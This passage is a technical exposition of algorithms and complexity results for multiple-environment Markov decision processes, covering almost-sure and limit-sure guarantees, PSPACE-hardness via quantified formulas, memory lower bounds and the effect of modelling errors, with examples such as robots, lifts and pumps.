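To run this fast, the program must store the result for every list it has solved, because many routes can lead to the same knowledge set. With 40 models and 100 states, the table could need about 110 trillion entries. A different version uses only polynomial memory. It solves each smaller problem when it needs the answer and keeps only the yes or no. Each call works on a strictly shorter list than the call that started it, so at most $|I|$ calls are unfinished at any time, and each needs only its own copy of the model and a record of its progress. This puts the problem in PSPACE, and a matching lower bound makes it PSPACE-complete.

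The memory-saving version may solve the same smaller problem repeatedly. Each call can start up to $|S|^2 \cdot |A|$ further calls, one per revealing transition, so the number of calls can grow like $(|S|^2 \cdot |A|)^{|I|}$, which is about $10^{46}$ for the example with 10 models. Suilen and colleagues prove a time bound of this form, multiplied by a polynomial, for their own recursive algorithm, and describe it as conservative. A practical implementation would store as many results as fit in memory.

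Both versions run in polynomial time if the number of models is fixed, but the degree of the memory-saving version's polynomial rises with that number.

### Why merging is not enough for reachability

A policy can be safe by never doing anything wrong, but to reach a goal it has to make progress in every model. A merged MDP can allow progress that is impossible in one of the models. Suppose a robot has to leave a hall that has two lifts. In model 1 only lift 1 works, and in model 2 only lift 2 works. A working lift arrives with probability 1/2 on each call and takes the robot out, while a broken one never arrives. In the merged MDP either lift may arrive, so a robot that keeps calling lift 1 leaves with probability 1, even though it would wait forever in model 2.

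A failed call to either lift is possible in both models, so it never shrinks the knowledge set. The robot can still succeed by alternating between the lifts. For reachability with two models, Raskin and Sankur similarly combine the two models' own policies by alternating between them, or by choosing one at random at each step, which needs no memory.

Alternating between plans forever can violate a parity condition, though. Suppose each change of plan takes the robot through a state whose number is odd and smaller than all the others. Either plan might satisfy the condition if the robot stuck to it, but a robot that keeps changing plans visits the odd state infinitely often and fails. The policy must therefore make the robot settle on one plan eventually, even though the robot may never learn which model is true.

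### Trying each model's policy in turn

A lemma of Chatterjee and colleagues gives a sufficient condition for such a policy to exist. For models in revealed form, let $W$ be a set of states, and suppose that for every model $i$ there is a policy $\sigma_i$ that satisfies the parity condition with probability 1 in model $i$ from every state in $W$, using only actions that stay inside $W$ in all the models. Then a single policy satisfies the parity condition with probability 1 in every model. The premise is easier to satisfy than the conclusion because it allows a different policy for each model.

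The proof constructs the policy. Each $\sigma_i$ can be memoryless and deterministic, so in model $i$ it produces a Markov chain whose runs end in bottom components, and the smallest number in each of these components is even. The combined policy starts with $i = 1$ and does the following:

1. Follow $\sigma_i$ for $|W|$ steps.
2. If the current state is *win* or lies in one of the bottom components that $\sigma_i$ has in model $i$, follow $\sigma_i$ forever. Otherwise go on to the next model, returning to the first after the last, and repeat step 1.

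The policy never leaves $W$, because all the actions it uses stay inside $W$ in every model. It also settles with probability 1, because until it settles, every round includes a turn for the true model's own policy, and each such turn has at least some fixed positive chance of reaching a bottom component within $|W|$ steps. With the two lifts, $W$ consists of the hall and *win*, so the robot calls each lift twice before switching to the other. In either model, the robot has a ¼ chance of still being in the hall after a round of four calls. After ten rounds that chance is about one in a million, and the chance that it stays there forever is zero.

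The policy may settle on $\sigma_i$ when the true model is some other model $j$. The agent still satisfies the condition, and it doesn't need to know that its guess was wrong. Let $D$ be the bottom component. The transitions that keep the run inside $D$ in model $i$ are not revealing, since a revealing transition would have ended in a trap, so they are all possible in model $j$ too. If model $j$ allows no other transitions from states in $D$, the run visits every state of $D$ infinitely often, just as in model $i$, and the smallest recurring number is even. If model $j$ does allow another transition from a state in $D$, that transition is impossible in model $i$ and therefore revealing, so it leads to a trap. The trap must be *win* because the policy never leaves $W$, and the run eventually takes such a transition with probability 1.

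The policy needs no randomisation and at most $|S| \cdot |I|$ memory nodes for each knowledge set. It starts afresh after each revealing transition, so it needs at most $|S| \cdot |I| \cdot 2^{|I|}$ nodes in total.

### Repeating until the set is stable

The algorithm has to find the largest set $W$ to which the lemma applies. It first puts the models in revealed form, using recursive calls as before, and gives *win* the number 0 and *lose* the number 1. Then it repeats three operations:

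1. For each model separately, compute the states from which some policy satisfies the parity condition with probability 1. Let $P$ be the states that pass in every model.
2. Merge the models, and compute the set $P'$ of states from which the agent can be sure of staying in $P$.
3. Delete everything outside $P'$, along with every action that could lead there.

It stops when $P'$ no longer changes.

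One round may not be enough, because deleting an action can remove the only way out in some model. Suppose the hall has one lift and a staircase, which leads to a stairwell in both models. In model 1, the lift is broken, but the stairwell opens onto the street. In model 2, the lift arrives on half of the calls, and the stairwell is a dead end that the robot cannot leave. In the first round, the hall passes in both models, because the robot can get out by the stairs in model 1 and by the lift in model 2. The stairwell fails in model 2, so the algorithm deletes it together with the action of taking the stairs. It keeps the hall, since the robot can stay there calling the lift. In the second round, there is no way out of the hall in model 1, so the algorithm deletes the hall and reports that no policy exists.

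That answer is correct, even though the robot can succeed with probability close to 1. It can call the lift twenty times and take the stairs only if every call fails. In model 2, this policy leads to the dead end with a probability of about one in a million. More calls would reduce that probability but never to zero, so the guarantee is limit-sure, not almost-sure.

The loop never deletes a state from which the agent could have won. Suppose the agent cannot be sure of staying in $P$. Then under every policy, the run reaches a state $q$ outside $P$ with positive probability in some model. By the definition of $P$, every policy starting from $q$ fails with positive probability in some model $j$. The path to $q$ has no revealing transitions, since those end in traps, so it is possible in model $j$ too. If the path instead ends in *lose*, we already know from the recursive call that no policy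 works from there. Every policy therefore fails with positive probability in at least one model.

Each round deletes at least one state or is the last, so there are at most about $|S|$ rounds. In each round, the algorithm solves $|I|$ ordinary parity problems, and each takes time proportional to $|S|$ times the number of transitions, which is at most $|S|^2 \cdot |A|$. Multiplying these together, and again storing the result for each list of models, gives

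$$O\big(|S|^4 \cdot |I| \cdot |A| \cdot 2^{|I|}\big).$$

With 100 states and 10 models, this is 100,000 times the bound for safety, although the loop may well stop after a few rounds. The number of models appears in the exponent in the same way in both bounds, so adding models increases both by a similar factor, even though this specification is more demanding.

### Making the knowledge set part of the state

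Van der Vegt and colleagues had earlier solved the reachability problem by building the knowledge set into the state. They construct a larger model, a belief-observation MDP, in which each state consists of an original state, the true model and the current knowledge set. The agent sees everything except the true model. A policy for the larger model needs no memory beyond the knowledge set, and one can find the winning states in time polynomial in the size of the larger model. But that model may have $|S| \cdot |I| \cdot 2^{|I|}$ states.

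To avoid storing the full table, they draw a graph of knowledge sets with an arrow from each set to the smaller sets that one transition can produce. The graph has no cycles, because the agent never has to reconsider a model it has ruled out. The algorithm can therefore solve the larger model one knowledge set at a time, treating every move to a smaller set as a trap it has already labelled. This is the same recursion as through revealed form. It needs memory of the order of $|S|^2 \cdot |A| \cdot |I|^2$. For 40 models with 100 states and 4 actions, that is about 64 million entries, compared with 110 trillion for the full table. Chatterjee and colleagues' version is simpler to implement, because each call only solves ordinary MDPs, for which standard programs exist.

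An algorithm with so little memory cannot in general write out the policy it has found. Van der Vegt and colleagues construct tasks with $2n$ models and about $4n$ states in which every successful policy needs at least $2^n$ memory nodes. The models come in $n$ pairs. The agent first receives $n$ signals, each ruling out one model of a different pair, and then has $n$ guesses at the true model. To be certain of success, it must guess the remaining model of each pair, so it has to remember all $n$ signals. With 40 models, a successful policy needs at least $2^{20}$ memory nodes, or about a million.

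The figure is less of a problem than it sounds for an agent that runs a program, since the program can store the same information in 20 bits. For a safety specification, the agent could store its current knowledge set and rerun the search before each action, choosing any action after which it can still win. This would need little memory, but each decision could take exponential time.

### Why Rabin pairs cannot be treated separately

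Suilen and colleagues extend the construction to Rabin conditions. They first prove that if any policy succeeds with probability 1, then so does one that depends only on the current state and the knowledge set. This holds for MEMDPs but not POMDPs, where the corresponding Rabin problem is undecidable.

In a single MDP, the standard method handles a Rabin condition one pair at a time. For each pair $(B, C)$, it finds the states from which the agent can, with probability 1, stay in $B$ forever and visit $C$ infinitely often. It then combines these states across all pairs and finds the states from which the agent can reach the combined set with probability 1. Suilen and colleagues give a small two-model example in which this method fails. The example has two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a condition with two pairs. Staying in $s_1$ forever satisfies the first pair, and staying in $s_2$ forever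 satisfies the second. The agent starts in $s_1$ and repeats one action. In model 1, it stays in $s_1$. In model 2, each step from $s_1$ takes it to $s_2$ with probability ½, and it stays there once it arrives.

The agent succeeds in both models. State $s_1$ does not pass the test for the first pair, because the agent leaves $s_1$ in model 2. Only $s_2$ passes the test for the second pair, and the agent never reaches $s_2$ in model 1. The standard method therefore gives the wrong answer, that the agent cannot win from $s_1$. It fails because the agent satisfies a different pair in each model and cannot tell, while it is still in $s_1$, which pair it will satisfy.

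The remedy is to apply the method to one knowledge set at a time. The move from $s_1$ to $s_2$ is revealing, so the algorithm first solves the problem that remains after that move, finds that the agent wins, and turns the move into a winning trap. It then adds the winning traps to both $B$ and $C$ of every pair. Now $s_1$ passes the test for the first pair, since the agent either stays in $s_1$ or ends in a winning trap. The method is correct within a fixed knowledge set because the remaining models differ there only in their moves to traps. The lemma about trying policies in turn also gives this result. Chatterjee and colleagues note that its characterisation of the winning states holds for every condition that does not depend on how a run begins, such as Rabin conditions.

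### Only the supports matter

Almost-sure guarantees depend only on the supports, so if two candidate models have the same support for every state and action, the algorithm can discard either one before it starts. Comparing two models takes one pass over their transitions.

Suppose an engineer combines three possible positions of an obstacle with ten levels of wheel slip, which makes 30 candidate models. If slipping is possible at every level but never certain, the models have only three different supports, and merging reduces the number of lists that the algorithm may have to solve from about a billion to at most eight. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions there are at most $2^{|S|^2 \cdot |A|}$ different supports, so the exponent in the time bound eventually stops growing with the number of models. This limit is only of theoretical interest, since it already exceeds 260,000 for three states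 and two actions. Merging works only for guarantees with probability 1, because whether a policy attains a threshold of 0.99 depends on how often the wheels slip.

The weights in a prior over the models do not matter either, provided that none is zero. Bordais and Raskin prove that a policy's average success probability under such a prior is 1 exactly when the policy succeeds with probability 1 in every model. This is because an average of numbers that are at most 1 can equal 1 only if all of them do. A modeller who cares only about almost-sure success therefore has to decide which models are possible, but not how likely each one is.

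### When the modeller is wrong about what is possible

The price of ignoring the size of probabilities is extreme sensitivity to whether they are zero. A single mistake can reverse the verdict in either direction:

| Mistake in the model | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|
| It omits a rare way for a pump to crash | may accept an unsafe policy |
| It omits a rare false reading of the probe | may accept a policy that rules out the true model |
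| It treats a working lift as broken | may reject a task that the agent can complete |
| It includes a crash that cannot happen | may reject a safe policy |
| It gives a clean probe a tiny error rate | may reject a policy that relies on the probe |
| It gives a broken lift a tiny chance of arriving | may accept a policy that waits forever |

How much a reversal matters depends on whether the agent takes the risk once or repeatedly. If the pump probe errs once in a billion readings, no reading shrinks the knowledge set, so the algorithm correctly reports that no policy is safe with probability 1. Yet the original policy fails with a probability of at most one in a billion. When the agent takes the same risk repeatedly, a tiny change in the odds of each attempt can greatly change the overall probability of success. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision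 Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tossing a coin until it lands heads, which eventually succeeds with probability 1 if heads has any chance and 0 if it has none. *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, 2011) proves that, for a class of games that includes MDPs, small changes in the probabilities have small effects on the best achievable probability of success as long as the supports stay the same. This can fail when the supports differ, even in a Markov chain, which involves no choices.

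For safety specifications, a simple precaution is to include any transition that is in doubt. Every run possible in the true model is then also possible in the enlarged one, so a policy that is safe in the enlarged model is safe in reality. The extra transitions may make the algorithm reject good policies, but they cannot make it accept a bad one. Including too many, however, can rule out every policy. Additive smoothing, a common way of estimating probabilities from counts, gives every transition a positive probability, so if the state space contains even one bad state, every policy may enter it and none counts as safe.

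The same precaution is unsound for reachability without a deadline, because the agent may rely on an imaginary transition to reach its goal. The modeller can instead list two candidate models, one with the doubtful transition and one without it, and ask for a policy that works in both. This is sound for every specification, but ten independent doubtful transitions give 1,024 models, and the number of models appears in the exponent.

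One observation is enough to show that a transition is possible, but samples alone can't show that it is impossible, just as they can't show that a policy never fails. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, prove that this is a problem even for a fixed policy in one model. The certificate they consider gives each state a non-negative rank that falls on average by at least a fixed amount per step until the agent reaches its goal. The expected number of remaining steps is such a rank. They describe a three-state process in which the agent stays in the middle state until a transition of probability $\varepsilon$ takes it to the goal. Until that transition occurs, the samples look exactly like those from a process in which the goal is unreachable and no certificate exists. When $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, a learner needs about 3 million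 samples to produce a correct certificate with 95% confidence, and the number grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a similar limit for learning safe policies, where the unseen transition may lead to a crash. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) avoids this limit by changing the specification to give later events less weight. Small errors in the probabilities then have small effects, and learning becomes possible without prior knowledge. But a specification that discounts late crashes no longer requires that the agent never crash.

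The other option is to assume a known $p_{\min}$, the same bound that lets a tester judge infinite behaviour from finite runs. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) uses it to recover the graph of an unknown MDP, treating a transition as absent if it hasn't appeared after enough attempts. To get every support right in ten models, each with 100 states and 4 actions, the modeller has to decide whether each of 400,000 possible transitions exists. With $p_{\min} = 0.01$, being 95% confident that all these decisions are correct takes 1,582 samples of each action in each state of each model, or 6.3 million in all. With $p_{\min}$ at one in a million, the total is about 64 billion.

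Akshay and colleagues call the assumption of a known $p_{\min}$ mild. It may be mild for a board game or a communication protocol, because the designer knows the rules, but it's a strong assumption for rare hardware faults. The modeller cannot get the bound from the samples, and if it is too high, they may declare a real fault impossible and obtain a certificate for a policy that can fail.

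## Why the search is hard in the worst case, and when it is not

The search algorithms above can take time exponential in the number of candidate models. Van der Vegt and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can replace them unless P equals PSPACE. Their proof translates quantified Boolean formulas, whose truth is a standard PSPACE-complete problem, into lists of models. In such a formula, "exists" and "for all" alternate:

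$$\exists x_1\, \forall y_1\, \cdots\, \exists x_n\, \forall y_n\; \Phi.$$

Each variable is true or false. $\Phi$ is a list of clauses, all of which must hold. A clause joins variables or negated variables (its literals) with "or", so it holds when at least one literal is true. We can read the formula as a game in which one player sets the $x$'s and wants every clause to hold, while an opponent sets the $y$'s. They move in the order written, so each choice can depend on earlier values but not later ones. The formula is true exactly when the player who sets the $x$'s can win however the opponent plays.

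### From a formula to a list of models

In the MEMDP, the agent sets the $x$'s and chance sets the $y$'s. There is one candidate model for each clause. Each variable $v$ has a state where it receives its value, and two further states, $v_\top$ and $v_\bot$, that record whether the value is true or false. There are also two traps, *win* and *lose*. A run goes through the variables in order:

1. At an $x$, the agent chooses true or false. At a $y$, chance picks each value with probability ½, whatever the agent does.
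2. If the new value makes a literal of clause $i$ true, model $i$ moves to *win*. Otherwise it moves to the next variable, or to *lose* if there are no more variables.

The models differ only in step 2. A formula with $2n$ variables and $m$ clauses gives $6n+2$ states, three actions and $m$ models, which a program can write out in polynomial time. The agent does not know which clause determines the outcome, so it has to make all of them true.

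If the formula is true, the agent can follow the first player's winning plan. Whatever values chance picks, the plan makes each clause $i$ true at some variable, and at that point model $i$ moves to *win*. The policy therefore succeeds in every model.

Now suppose that some policy reaches *win* with probability 1 in every model. We can assume that it is deterministic. Every run ends after a limited number of steps, so a policy that succeeds with probability 1 has no failing runs at all, and replacing a random choice with one of its options cannot create any. Let the first player copy this policy. If the opponent could still leave some clause $i$ false, chance would pick the same values in model $i$ with probability at least $2^{-n}$, and the run would end in *lose*. This contradicts the assumption, so the first player always wins and the formula is true. (If all the clauses become true early,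 no model reaches the next variable, and the player can set the remaining $x$'s arbitrarily.)

A run moves on to the next variable only in models whose clause is not yet true, so the knowledge set here is the list of clauses the agent still has to make true.

The classical hardness proof for POMDPs already hid a clause from the agent. As Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) recount in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, nature draws a clause at random and the agent must choose values without seeing which one.

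### A formula with two clauses

Van der Vegt and colleagues illustrate the construction with

$$\forall x \, \exists y \; [(x \lor y) \land (\lnot x \lor \lnot y)].$$

This formula means that for each value of $x$, $y$ can take the opposite value, which is true. Model 1 stands for the first clause and model 2 for the second.

| Value that chance gives $x$ | Model 1: $x \lor y$ | Model 2: $\lnot x \lor \lnot y$ |
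|---|---|---|
| true | *win* at once | *win* only if the agent sets $y$ to false |
| false | *win* only if the agent sets $y$ to true | *win* at once |

The policy "give $y$ the opposite value to $x$" succeeds with probability 1 in both models. It needs one bit of memory, because the agent sets $y$ from the same state whatever the value of $x$. An agent without memory can only set $y$ to true with some fixed probability $p$. It succeeds with probability $½ + p/2$ in model 1 and $1 - p/2$ in model 2. These probabilities add up to 3/2, so the lower one is at most ¾.

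If we swap the quantifiers to get $\exists y \, \forall x$, the agent has to set $y$ before chance sets $x$. Setting $y$ to true wins at once in model 1, but in model 2 chance then sets $x$ to true half the time and the run ends in *lose*. Setting $y$ to false loses in model 1 when chance sets $x$ to false, which also happens half the time. So no policy succeeds with probability 1 in both models, which matches the formula being false, since no single value of $y$ differs from both values of $x$.

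### No cycles and no difficult probabilities

Every run in the construction ends within $4n$ steps and never returns to a state it has left, so the difficulty does not come from long or repetitive behaviour. The only probabilities are 0, ½ and 1. The random steps are the same in every model, so the agent cannot learn anything about the model from their frequencies, and the problem would be just as hard if the two values were not equally likely.

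Suilen and colleagues use the same models to prove that almost-sure safety is PSPACE-hard. Every run ends in either *win* or *lose*, so a policy reaches *win* with probability 1 exactly when it never enters *lose*. The problem is also PSPACE-hard for parity and Rabin conditions, because they can express reachability.

The proof relies on random transitions, however. If all transitions are deterministic, the run is the same in every remaining model until a revealing transition splits the list. At most $|I|-1$ splits can occur, and the agent needs at most $|S|$ steps between splits. A successful policy is then short enough to write down and check in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP. Bovy and colleagues prove a similar result for maximising reward over a fixed number of steps, even when the agent does not see the full state.

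### Exponentially many memory nodes, but few bits

The two-clause task needs only one bit of memory. The earlier example of $n$ signals followed by $n$ guesses needs much more, which van der Vegt and colleagues prove by a counting argument. The task has $2n$ models and $4n+3$ states. Signal $j$ is either $a_j$ or $b_j$. Model $2j-1$ always sends $a_j$, model $2j$ always sends $b_j$, and every other model sends each with probability ½. Seeing $a_j$ rules out model $2j$, and seeing $b_j$ rules out model $2j-1$. After $n$ signals, the knowledge set contains one model from each pair, so there are $2^n$ possible sets. The agent wins if it guesses correctly and reaches a dead end after $n$ wrong guesses.

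Suppose two different signal sequences could lead a controller to the same memory node. It could then make the same $n$ guesses after either sequence. But the sequences leave two different sets of $n$ models, which together contain at least $n+1$ models, so the guesses miss at least one. The controller fails with positive probability in that model. A successful controller, even a randomised one, therefore needs a different node for each of the $2^n$ sequences.

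A controller needs this much memory to succeed with probability 1, but one with a single node too few may fail only very rarely. If it confuses only two sequences that differ in a single signal, it can succeed with probability 1 in all models but one and fail in that one with probability $2^{-(n-1)}$, which is about two in a million when there are 40 models.

A program needs only $n$ bits of storage to represent the $2^n$ nodes. Choosing the right action is also easy in this task, since the $j$-th guess is $2j-1$ if signal $j$ was $a_j$ and $2j$ otherwise.

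In other tasks, choosing an action can take a lot of computation. When the agent sets an $x$ in a task built from a formula, it has to know whether the rest of the formula is true for each value it could choose, and the rest is itself a quantified formula with fewer variables.

Even if this work is done in advance, some solvable tasks probably have no short program that lets the agent choose quickly. If every solvable task had such a program, one could decide any quantified formula by guessing the program and checking that it succeeds for every outcome of chance. Any number of alternations between "exists" and "for all" would then reduce to one "exists" followed by one "for all", which most complexity theorists think is impossible.

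### Policies without memory

Van der Vegt and colleagues also prove that deciding whether some memoryless policy succeeds with probability 1 in every model is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because success with probability 1 depends only on which actions the policy may choose in each state. A table of these actions needs at most $|S| \cdot |A|$ bits, and a graph search can check it in each model. The same argument applies to controllers with more memory nodes if their tables are small enough to write out.

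The hardness proof uses a formula with only "exists" variables. Deciding whether such a formula is true is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. The corresponding models have no randomness. A deterministic policy reaches each variable by only one history, so memory does not help, and a memoryless policy succeeds exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

If NP and PSPACE differ, as most researchers believe, looking for a memoryless policy is easier than looking for one that may use memory. But even if no memoryless policy succeeds, a policy with memory may still do so, as in the two-clause example.

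Restricting memory may help less when the requirement is numerical. If the agent must earn a given expected reward in its worst model, the exact probabilities of its actions matter. Bovy and colleagues consider policies that depend only on the current state and the time. They prove that finding one that meets this requirement is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, a problem whose complexity lies between NP and PSPACE.

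### When the number of models is fixed

The hardness proof needs one model for each clause in the formula. For any fixed number of models, the search takes polynomial time. Raskin and Sankur proved this for two models, and Suilen et al. and Chatterjee et al. both extended it to any fixed number. The earlier time bound for safety quadruples when the number of states doubles, and it doubles with each extra model.

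The table applies the safety bound, $|S|^2 \cdot |A| \cdot 2^{|I|}$, to models with 100 states and 4 actions, assuming a computer that performs a billion steps per second.

| Models | Possible lists, $2^{\lvert I\rvert}$ | Time at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.2 milliseconds |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.04 seconds |
| 20 | about 1 million | 42 seconds |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 12 hours |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 1.4 years |
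| 50 | about 1.1 quadrillion | 1,400 years |

The search may take much less computation than the worst case, because many knowledge sets may never arise. Suppose a robot walks down a corridor of 40 cells, one of which has a hole, and a sensor shows whether the hole is in the next cell. Each of the 40 possible positions of the hole is one model. The robot checks the cells in order, so at any time it either knows where the hole is or knows that it is further on. Only 79 knowledge sets are possible, and an algorithm that explores only these finishes almost immediately. If the robot could inspect the cells in any order, every non-empty set of cells could arise, which gives about 1.1 trillion knowledge sets.

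Merging models with equal supports also leaves fewer models to consider, as in the example of the obstacle and the slipping wheels. Merging does not help with the models built from a formula, because different clauses give different supports.

Bordais and Raskin note that the same complexity results apply when there is a prior over the models and the policy's average success probability must be 1.

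### When any chance of success is enough

The search becomes as easy as for a single MDP if the policy needs only a positive probability of success in every model. Suilen and colleagues prove that such a policy exists exactly when each model, taken alone, has a policy with a positive probability of success, so an algorithm can solve the models separately. The agent can combine these policies by drawing a model uniformly at random at the start and following that model's policy forever. It draws the true model with probability $1/|I|$, and then has a positive chance of success.

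The theorem holds if the agent draws one policy at random at the start and keeps to it. The appendix proof by Suilen and colleagues mixes the policies at every step, which does not work for safety. Suppose action $a$ is harmless in model 1 but causes a crash in model 2, and action $b$ does the reverse. An agent that draws again at every step has a ½ chance of crashing each time, so it eventually crashes with probability 1. If it draws only once, it stays safe forever with probability ½ in either model.

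This is a very weak guarantee, since with 40 models the combined policy may succeed only one time in 40. The next table, adapted from Suilen and colleagues, compares this guarantee with the almost-sure one. Each entry gives the complexity class for which the problem is complete. NL is a class within P whose problems need only a logarithmic amount of memory.

| Specification | Almost sure, fixed number of models | Almost sure, any number of models | Almost sure, POMDP | Positive probability, any number of models | Positive probability, POMDP |
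|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | P | PSPACE | EXPTIME | NL | NL |
| Stay safe | P | PSPACE | EXPTIME | P | EXPTIME |
| Visit a set infinitely often | P | PSPACE | EXPTIME | P | undecidable |
| Eventually stay in a set forever | P | PSPACE | undecidable | P | EXPTIME |
| Parity or Rabin | P | PSPACE | undecidable | P | undecidable |

### Typical instances and unproven assumptions

PSPACE-completeness concerns the worst inputs as their size grows, so the models in a particular engineering problem may still be easy to solve together. Formulas with only ten or twenty clauses are easy, so the construction produces hard tasks only when the number of models is large. An algorithm with a poor worst case can also do well in practice. Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, study a related PSPACE-complete problem and give an exponential-time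 algorithm that clearly outperforms the earlier exact method on benchmarks.

The lower bound on time is also conditional, since nobody has proved that P and PSPACE differ. Even a proof that they differ would not show that the time has to double with each extra model.

The lower bound on memory does not depend on any assumption about complexity classes, because its proof only counts signal sequences. A controller written as a table would need $2^n$ nodes for the signalling task even if P equalled PSPACE.

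## Accepting a small probability of failure

If the pump probe sometimes errs, no policy reaches *done* with probability 1 in all three models. But an agent can make its probability of failure as small as the designer likes by taking enough readings. Suppose each reading is red with probability 0.9 in model 1 and 0.1 in models 2 and 3, independently of earlier readings. The agent takes an odd number of readings, then starts pump 2 if most were red and pump 1 if most were green. It crashes in model 1 if most readings are green and in model 2 if most are red, and it never crashes in model 3.

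| Readings | Success probability in the worst model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.972 |
| 5 | 0.991 |
| 7 | 0.997 |

The guarantee is limit-sure because, for any positive probability of error, some number of readings is enough. This depends on the agent being able to choose how many readings to take. If the plant allows at most five, the worst-case value is below 1.

### How many observations are enough

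Suppose a transition has probability $d_1$ in one model and $d_2$ in another, and let $\eta = |d_1 - d_2|$. The agent tries the action $K$ times and picks the model whose probability is closer to the observed frequency. It picks the wrong model only if the frequency differs from the true probability by at least $\eta/2$, toward the other model's. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of this is at most $e^{-2K(\eta/2)^2}$. Setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $K$ gives Raskin and Sankur's bound of $2\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\eta^2$ observations.

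For the probe, $\eta$ is 0.8, and the bound requires 15 readings for an error of 1%, although five are actually enough. If the gap is only 0.1, the bound rises to 922 readings, although about 540 would be enough with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. Dividing the gap by ten multiplies the number of readings by a hundred, whereas reducing the error from 1% to 0.01% only doubles it.

With more than two candidate models, Chatterjee and colleagues take one model's probability as a reference and separate the models that share it from those that don't. If the other models' probabilities lie both above and below the reference, the agent can err in two directions, so $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ should be $\ln(2/\varepsilon)$. This raises the two figures to 17 and 1,060.

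The bound is on the number of observations, not steps. If the agent needs 50 steps on average to return to where it can repeat the experiment, 922 observations take about 46,000 steps.

### Deciding whether a limit-sure guarantee exists

Chatterjee and colleagues give a recursive algorithm that works on ever shorter lists of models, like the one for almost-sure guarantees. With one model, the two guarantees coincide. With several, the algorithm does the following:

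1. Put the models in revealed form, redirecting each revealing transition to *win* if a limit-sure guarantee exists from there for the remaining models, and to *lose* otherwise.
2. Find the parts of the state space where the agent can experiment for as long as it likes. These are the common end-components, sets of states and actions within which the agent can, in every model, stay forever and get from any state to any other.
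3. If a component contains a transition whose probability differs between models, use it to split the list in two, and run the whole algorithm on each part. If the component is winning for both parts, turn it into a winning trap.
4. For each model $i$, find the states from which some policy satisfies the specification with probability 1 in model $i$ while staying among the states that are limit-surely winning for all the other models.
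5. Use the almost-sure algorithm to find the states from which a single policy reaches, with probability 1 in every model, a state found in step 4.

The noisy probe illustrates step 3. In every model, the agent can keep reading the probe forever, and the frequency of red splits the list into {1} and {2, 3}. Pump 2 works in model 1, and pump 1 works in models 2 and 3, so a limit-sure guarantee exists. The agent reads the probe until it has identified the right part with an error probability of at most $\varepsilon$, then follows the policy for that part.

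The hall with one lift and a staircase illustrates step 4. In model 2, the lift works, and calling it gets the robot out with probability 1. In model 1, the robot can still get out by the stairs as long as it waits in the hall. It can therefore test for model 2 first and rule it out after enough failed calls. It could not test for model 1 first, because the stairs are a dead end in model 2. Chatterjee and colleagues identify finding a suitable order as the main difficulty when there are many models.

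As with the almost-sure algorithm, the recursion needs only polynomial memory, and the problem is PSPACE-complete. Its hardness follows from the same models built from formulas, since every run there ends within a fixed number of steps and the limit-sure and almost-sure guarantees coincide. For any fixed number of models, the problem takes polynomial time. A version that stores its results runs in time

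$$O\big(|S|^4 \cdot |I| \cdot |A| \cdot 2^{2|I|}\big),$$

which is about a thousand times the almost-sure bound for ten models and a million times for twenty. For POMDPs, by contrast, the limit-sure problem is undecidable even for reachability.

The algorithm uses the probabilities only to check which transitions are possible and whether two models assign them the same probability. The size of any difference does not affect the result. If the probe read red with probability 0.5001 in model 1 and 0.5 in the others, a limit-sure guarantee would still exist, but the bound for a 1% error would be about 921 million readings. Before relying on such a guarantee, a designer therefore has to work out how long the policy would take.

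When probabilities are estimated from finite data, two estimates usually differ by chance, even if the true probabilities are equal. The algorithm would then treat the models as distinguishable and might certify a task that the agent cannot do. A modeller can guard against this by using the same probability in both models unless the data clearly show a difference.

It is also unsafe to merge models just because they have the same supports. The three probe models have the same supports until the agent starts a pump, yet the frequency of red is the information the agent needs. Chatterjee and colleagues leave open whether another way of merging models could keep the number of models out of the exponent.

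### Why thresholds below 1 require randomisation

Deterministic policies are enough for limit-sure guarantees, but not for lower thresholds. Without a probe, every deterministic choice of pump has a worst-case success probability of 0, while choosing uniformly at random achieves ⅔. Randomising spreads failures across the models rather than preventing them, so the agent sometimes fails in each model instead of always failing in one.

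Randomising works only if the true model does not depend on the agent's random draw. The pumps meet this condition because one is already faulty when the agent chooses. If a saboteur could see which pump the agent drew and then damage it, randomising would not help.

When a policy's score is its average success under a fixed prior, the agent gains nothing by randomising. A randomised policy's score is a weighted mean of the scores of deterministic policies, so at least one of them scores at least as high.

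### When no finite memory is enough

With several models, the best policy for a reachability specification may need unbounded memory. Raskin and Sankur prove this with a two-model example, adapted here to the pumps. There are two pumps, and pump $i$ is faulty in model $i$. The probe reads red with probability 0.9 in model 1 and 0.1 in model 2. After each reading, there is a probability of ½ that the agent must start a pump immediately. Otherwise, it takes another reading.

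The best policy starts pump 2 if there are more red readings than green, pump 1 if there are more green, and chooses by coin toss if the numbers are equal. It succeeds with probability about 0.919 in either model.

No finite-state controller does quite as well, because there is no limit to how far one colour can get ahead. A deterministic controller with $m$ nodes must end up in the same node after at least two of the $m+1$ opening runs of 0, 2, 4, …, $2m$ red readings. If those two runs have 4 and 10 red readings, for example, then after seven green readings in a row, green is ahead in the first history and red in the second. The controller treats both histories alike, so it must do worse than the best policy in at least one of them.

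Such histories are so rare that the loss is tiny. A controller that ignores everything after the third reading succeeds with probability 0.918. In general, finite-memory policies can come as close as one likes to the success probabilities of any policy.

### Two models and no cycles can already be hard

With two models, almost-sure and limit-sure guarantees take polynomial time to decide, but Raskin and Sankur prove that deciding whether a policy can meet given thresholds is NP-hard, even if no run ever returns to a state it has left. Their proof reduces from the NP-hard problem of deciding whether whole numbers $v_1, \ldots, v_n$ can be divided into two groups with the same product.

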